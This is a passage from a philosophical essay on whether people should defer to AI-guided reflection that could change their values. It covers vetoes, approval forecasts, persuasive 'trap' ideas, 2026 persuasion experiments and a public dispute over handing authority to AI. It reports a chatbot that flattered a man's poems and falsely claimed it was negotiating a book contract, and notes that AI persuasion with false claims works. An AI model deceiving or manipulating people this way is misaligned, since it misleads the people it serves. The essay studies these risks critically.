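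This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep their present values forever, but it is less persuasive to someone who cares how values change. Parents know their daughter's values will change at any university, but they would still keep her away from one that drugged its students.

Another argument appeals to what people would want if they knew more. A woman about to drink from a glass has a reason to put it down if she would do so on learning that it contained poison. Bentham's Bulldog infers that people have a reason to pursue an aim now if they know further reflection would lead them to pursue it. But the woman already wants to stay alive, and the information only helps her do so. Her case gives no reason to defer to reflection that would change her ultimate aims. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an idealised self would care about anything objectively worth caring about. That may be so,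 but then the argument is the objectivist's case for deference and depends on the same conditions. There must be a fact about what is worth caring about, and people need evidence that the process brings them closer to it.

### The case for holding back

On a popular view in ethics, a person should value whatever she would value under ideal conditions. If that is right, the result of ideal reflection has authority over her because it is correct by definition. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal. If there is no independent truth about value, nobody can choose between processes of reflection by checking which one leads to it.

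Full information is the obvious condition for endorsing reflection in advance, since it removes mistakes about how to get what one wants. But a woman torn between her friends and a possible child may still be torn when she knows every fact about both lives. The order in which she learns things could also matter. If she spends the first year of her reflection among parents and the second among happily childless people, she may reach a different conclusion than if she had met them in the reverse order.

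She could choose the process by her present views about how to reflect, but she may be as divided about those as she is about having children, and she presumably wants to be able to discover that her favourite method is a bad one. She also can't leave the choice to her idealised self, because she needs a process to find out who that is. Requiring only that people who complete the process approve of it would not help, because a cult that thoroughly reshaped its members would meet that requirement.

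Idealised selves can still be useful as advisers. If nearly every version of the woman who had thought longer and knew more came to reject some cruelty she now tolerates, she would have good reason to listen, even if they disagreed about having children. But she would still have to decide how far to trust them. If she learned that years of reflection would make her ruthless, she could take that as a reason to distrust the reflection.

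How much a person risks by deferring depends on how settled her values are. Someone with no firm view about what people owe to distant generations has little to lose and may learn a good deal. Someone who has given her life to a cause could lose what she most wants to protect, so for her the process carries a risk even if there turns out to be no right answer.

A more practical worry is who decides when AI takes part in people's reflection. A company might release a persuasive moral adviser because its competitors were about to, and accept whatever effect this had on people's values. On a more cautious view, AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want and keep their options open in the meantime, while people decide when and how it takes part. This view allows a great deal of AI help, but not the use of an AI's verdict as a substitute for the arguments through which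 people change their minds and reach agreement with one another. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that there may not be enough time for this, but even if an emergency requires fast decisions about safety, people do not have to decide quickly what is ultimately valuable.

People may also be reluctant to change suddenly, even in a direction they expect to approve of. A woman might think that moral change has been mostly for the better and expect her own values to improve over the next twenty years, but still refuse to press a button that would give her those values tonight. Even if changes of values are usually improvements, this one might not be, and a slower change would give her time to notice. Her reluctance may therefore be more than a bias towards the familiar. She could also accept part of the change at once. Few people would object to losing their false beliefs about the world or having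 their contradictions pointed out, so she might press a button that did only that and keep her basic concerns until she had thought about them.

### A preview and a veto

Endorsement would be safer if people could see the result of a reflection process, and reject it if they wished, before anyone acted on it. They would then be endorsing only the process in advance.

The value of a veto depends on whether people can tell good results from bad ones. Suppose that 80% of the results a process might produce are good. People who see a preview reject 90% of the bad results, but they also reject half of the good ones because they look strange. Of every 100 results, they accept 40 good ones and 2 bad ones, so about 95% of what they accept is good. But they also turn down 40 good results and keep their old values, including any mistakes in them. If the results are so alien that people reject half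 of the good and half of the bad, they accept 40 good ones and 10 bad ones, so 80% of what they accept is good, the same as without the veto.

The second case is the likely one if understanding a result requires having already changed. The vampires' friend could watch a film of her future nights and learn what she would do and eat, but not what any of it would mean to her. An AI could likewise show people a world full of activity they have no concept for, and assure them that the activity is something like happiness. If they refused that world, it would be only because they did not understand it.

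Where people do understand the result, the veto returns the decision to their present values. The landowner who despises the peasants would see a preview of his kinder self and refuse the change. Bentham's Bulldog objects to human vetoes on similar grounds, comparing them to letting a beginner overrule the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works for decisions with an agreed goal, as in chess, where Carlsen and the beginner both want to win and Carlsen is better at it. Someone who vetoes an AI's values may accept that the AI is highly capable but doubt that it shares their goals.

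A preview can also change the person who sees it. The stranger a result is, the more the AI has to explain, and the explanation may win people over whether or not the result is good. People might avoid this by asking for proof that the result has certain properties instead of a preview. Cryptographers have methods for proving that something has a property without revealing anything else about it. In principle, an AI might use such a method to prove, for example, that its conclusions would never permit torture. But people can only ask for proof of properties they can already define precisely, and the mistakes they most need to catch may be ones they have not thought of.

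### Forecasts of approval

People who cannot judge a result themselves could ask an AI to predict how they would feel about it afterwards. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that such predictions cannot settle a choice that would change the chooser. A system can estimate whether an applicant will get into a university or find a job, but not what it will mean for her to become the person who lives that life. A score or a percentage can make this deeper uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty about outcomes.

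Ji builds on Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. Someone who follows an AI's recommendations may seem to herself and others to be opting when the system has already determined which futures look realistic or responsible. She is then converting or drifting without knowing it, which Ji calls the *illusion of opting*. In one of the paper's cases, a security guard in Guangdong, China, showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months, it praised them, told him it was negotiating a contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent, but no agent came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

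The guard's case mainly involves deception, so it is weak evidence for a problem that would remain even if the predictions were honest. Ji has a better example, in which a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable. AI is also changing the future it recommends, by automating the junior jobs the degree used to lead to, but nobody has lied to the student.

Ji wants AI systems to state which values their recommendations assume and what the systems cannot know. Ji also wants institutions to keep records of those assumptions and help people return to paths they abandoned on an AI's advice. These measures would help someone choosing a career, but they would help less with a process that changes a whole society's values, because afterwards there may be nobody who wants to return.

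Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that 99% of people would approve of the values they reached with its help. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem showed, this is evidence for the process only if bad processes would win approval less often than good ones. Forethought describes a case in which they would not. A future dictator could design citizens who wanted to obey, and would not need surveillance because nobody would rebel. A forecast of unanimous approval would be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the regime was good. Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI that also guides the reflection can make its prediction come true.

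Other forecasts would be more useful. An AI could predict who would regret the change and why, or whether people who began with different values would end up agreeing. It could also predict things outsiders can check, such as how many people would try to leave.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before they may carry it out. This would make it harder for one company to impose its own values. The AIs' agreement is stronger evidence that the plan is good if their mistakes are independent. If each of three AIs has a 10% chance of approving a given bad plan, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. If they learned from the same texts and share a blind spot, it could be as high as 10%.

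### Small steps and ideas that spread

People could also change gradually and keep the power to go back. Bentham's Bulldog favours testing AIs on smaller decisions first and, if the handover comes early, keeping a legal way for people to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. But a person can approve every step and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go, like the woman who gave up her volunteering one evening at a time. With reflection, even a single step might be enough to capture someone.

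Some ideas spread because they are good, and others because they are hard to give up. A creed might forbid its followers to consider alternatives. People break such rules today, but better technology might let them make themselves obey. Forethought gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to. An AI that searched for persuasive ideas might find some far more gripping than any people have come up with.

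An idea is a *trap* if most people who seriously consider it adopt it permanently, and it is much worse than what they would have reached by careful reflection. If 1% of unfamiliar moral views are traps, and everyone who considers a trap adopts it, a person who considers 100 unfamiliar views has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of avoiding every trap. She would be safer considering only five, but then she might never meet the view that would have corrected her worst mistake. Considering the views slowly does not reduce the risk, because the risk depends on how many she considers. Nor does being free to return to her earlier views, since someone who has adopted a trap no longer wants to.

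To escape this conflict, people would have to tell good persuasive ideas from bad ones without first being persuaded. They might have an AI simulate how someone would respond to an idea and examine whether the argument for it convinced her or merely exploited a weakness. That requires deciding which ways of being convinced are legitimate, and reflection might change people's views about this too. A simpler rule is to listen only to views that allow people to keep listening to other views. This rule would exclude the crudest traps, but a subtler one could permit further discussion while making people lose interest in it.

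Having people reflect in different ways might be a better protection. If ten communities used different methods and one fell into a trap, the other nine could notice and warn newcomers. This would work only as long as the trapped community could not impose its views on the rest.

### How far conversations with AI move people

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how strongly current AI systems can influence opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat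 about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the final study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. So people's agreement with an AI after a long discussion is weak evidence that the AI was right.

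Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the three opinion studies again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) compared with the groups whose chatbot did not do this. In a simple count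 of supporters, the difference was about 1 percentage point and could have been due to chance. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Only 60% of the hidden-persuasion group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Even if the whole effect came from those people, it averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such conversations.

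That reassurance doesn't extend to AI-guided reflection. People who join a reflection process do so to discuss their values, so they are closer to the group that had the openly persuasive conversation. They would also have many such conversations over a long time, which neither experiment tested.

People can, however, change their opinions without changing their values. Someone who stops supporting a basic income may have come to think that it costs too much, while caring about poverty as much as before. Someone who gives 21 pence more to a charity may have learned how much it can do with the money. Neither experiment measured what people ultimately cared about, and the effects faded, which suggests that most participants had not changed deeply.

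The direction of the shifts is more worrying. In the open conversations, Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each person's view, and it moved supporters of a basic income away from the policy and opponents towards it. Both groups may have heard good points they had overlooked. But the researchers' instruction determined which way each person moved, so the shifts are not evidence for either view. A reflection process would be more trustworthy if an AI arguing for a false or cruel conclusion persuaded people much less than one arguing for a sound conclusion. Researchers could test this before anyone relied on the process.

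### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a related question, whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman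 of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

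The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but does not quite settle what to do about reflection. Accident statistics can show whether an AI should drive because nearly everyone agrees on what a safe car journey is, but no such statistics could show whether an AI should decide what a society values. A reflection process can also look like a task, since someone could ask an AI to work out humanity's considered values and report back. Whether the AI then governs depends on whether people remain free to reject the report.

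### Where the comparison with one person's choice breaks down

A woman who decides to become a parent changes her own values, whereas a reflection process that shapes a society's laws, or the use of distant planets, would affect people who never agreed to it. On Pettigrew's account, she may favour her later self because she is choosing on behalf of all her selves, but nobody is related to other people as she is to her own selves. People who endorse the process in advance would impose an unknown result on those who do not, and telling the objectors that their descendants will be glad does not answer their objection.

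Giving everyone a veto would block almost anything. If each of 100 groups independently had a 95% chance of accepting a result, all of them would accept it less than 1% of the time. A majority vote would avoid this but would overrule some people about their deepest values. The parliament that Bentham's Bulldog describes gives its seats to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Someone must therefore choose a method of reflection before the parliament can meet, so the parliament cannot settle a disagreement about that choice.

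Bentham's Bulldog offers three replies to the objection that handing decisions to AIs would disenfranchise people. One is that most future minds may be digital, and human rule might neglect their interests entirely. If AIs looked after them better, billions of beings could benefit for every person who lost influence. But many of these beings will exist only if someone decides to create them, and the reflection is supposed to determine, among other things, whether they can be harmed or benefited at all. Someone who now doubts that they can has little reason to accept an argument that assumes they can.

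Another reply is a bargain in which people would keep control of the solar system and reflective AIs would decide what happens further away, where most people today want very little. This is more promising because people would defer only about things they hardly care about. It might still fail because, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, most people could be horrified if the AIs filled distant space with an immense number of lives barely worth living. The AIs would also have to keep the bargain after their values had changed.

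Bentham's Bulldog also replies that the quality of a society's decisions may matter more than who makes them. People already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and few object that children cannot vote. But voters can judge their representatives by values they already hold, and remove them. People who could not follow an AI's reasons would have much less to judge it by.

The comparison with parenthood also depends on the person who makes the choice being the one who later judges it. If an AI reflects on people's behalf, they may live under values that they never come to hold. In that case, they would not get the later approval that a parent can expect. They also would not be aspiring in Callard's sense, since an aspirant has to come to grasp the value herself.

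Paul's problem arises because some experiences can't be imagined beforehand, but AI-driven reflection may work mainly by argument. In principle, people can follow an argument step by step in advance, and someone can see that two of her beliefs conflict without living through anything new. So Paul's problem may often not arise. Ullmann-Margalit's problem remains, because an argument can also change a person's basic standards, and that person must then decide whether to judge the change by the old standards or the new ones.

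An AI could simulate the same person's reflection many times, changing the order of the arguments or the adviser who presents them, whereas nobody can have a first child several times in different circumstances and compare what she came to value. If the person reached much the same view in every run, the order and the adviser would be unlikely to explain it. If her conclusions varied from run to run, she would know that the process had not found what she "really" values, and that whoever chose the order had chosen her conclusions. Either result would be evidence only about her, and would not oblige anyone else to live by what she concluded.
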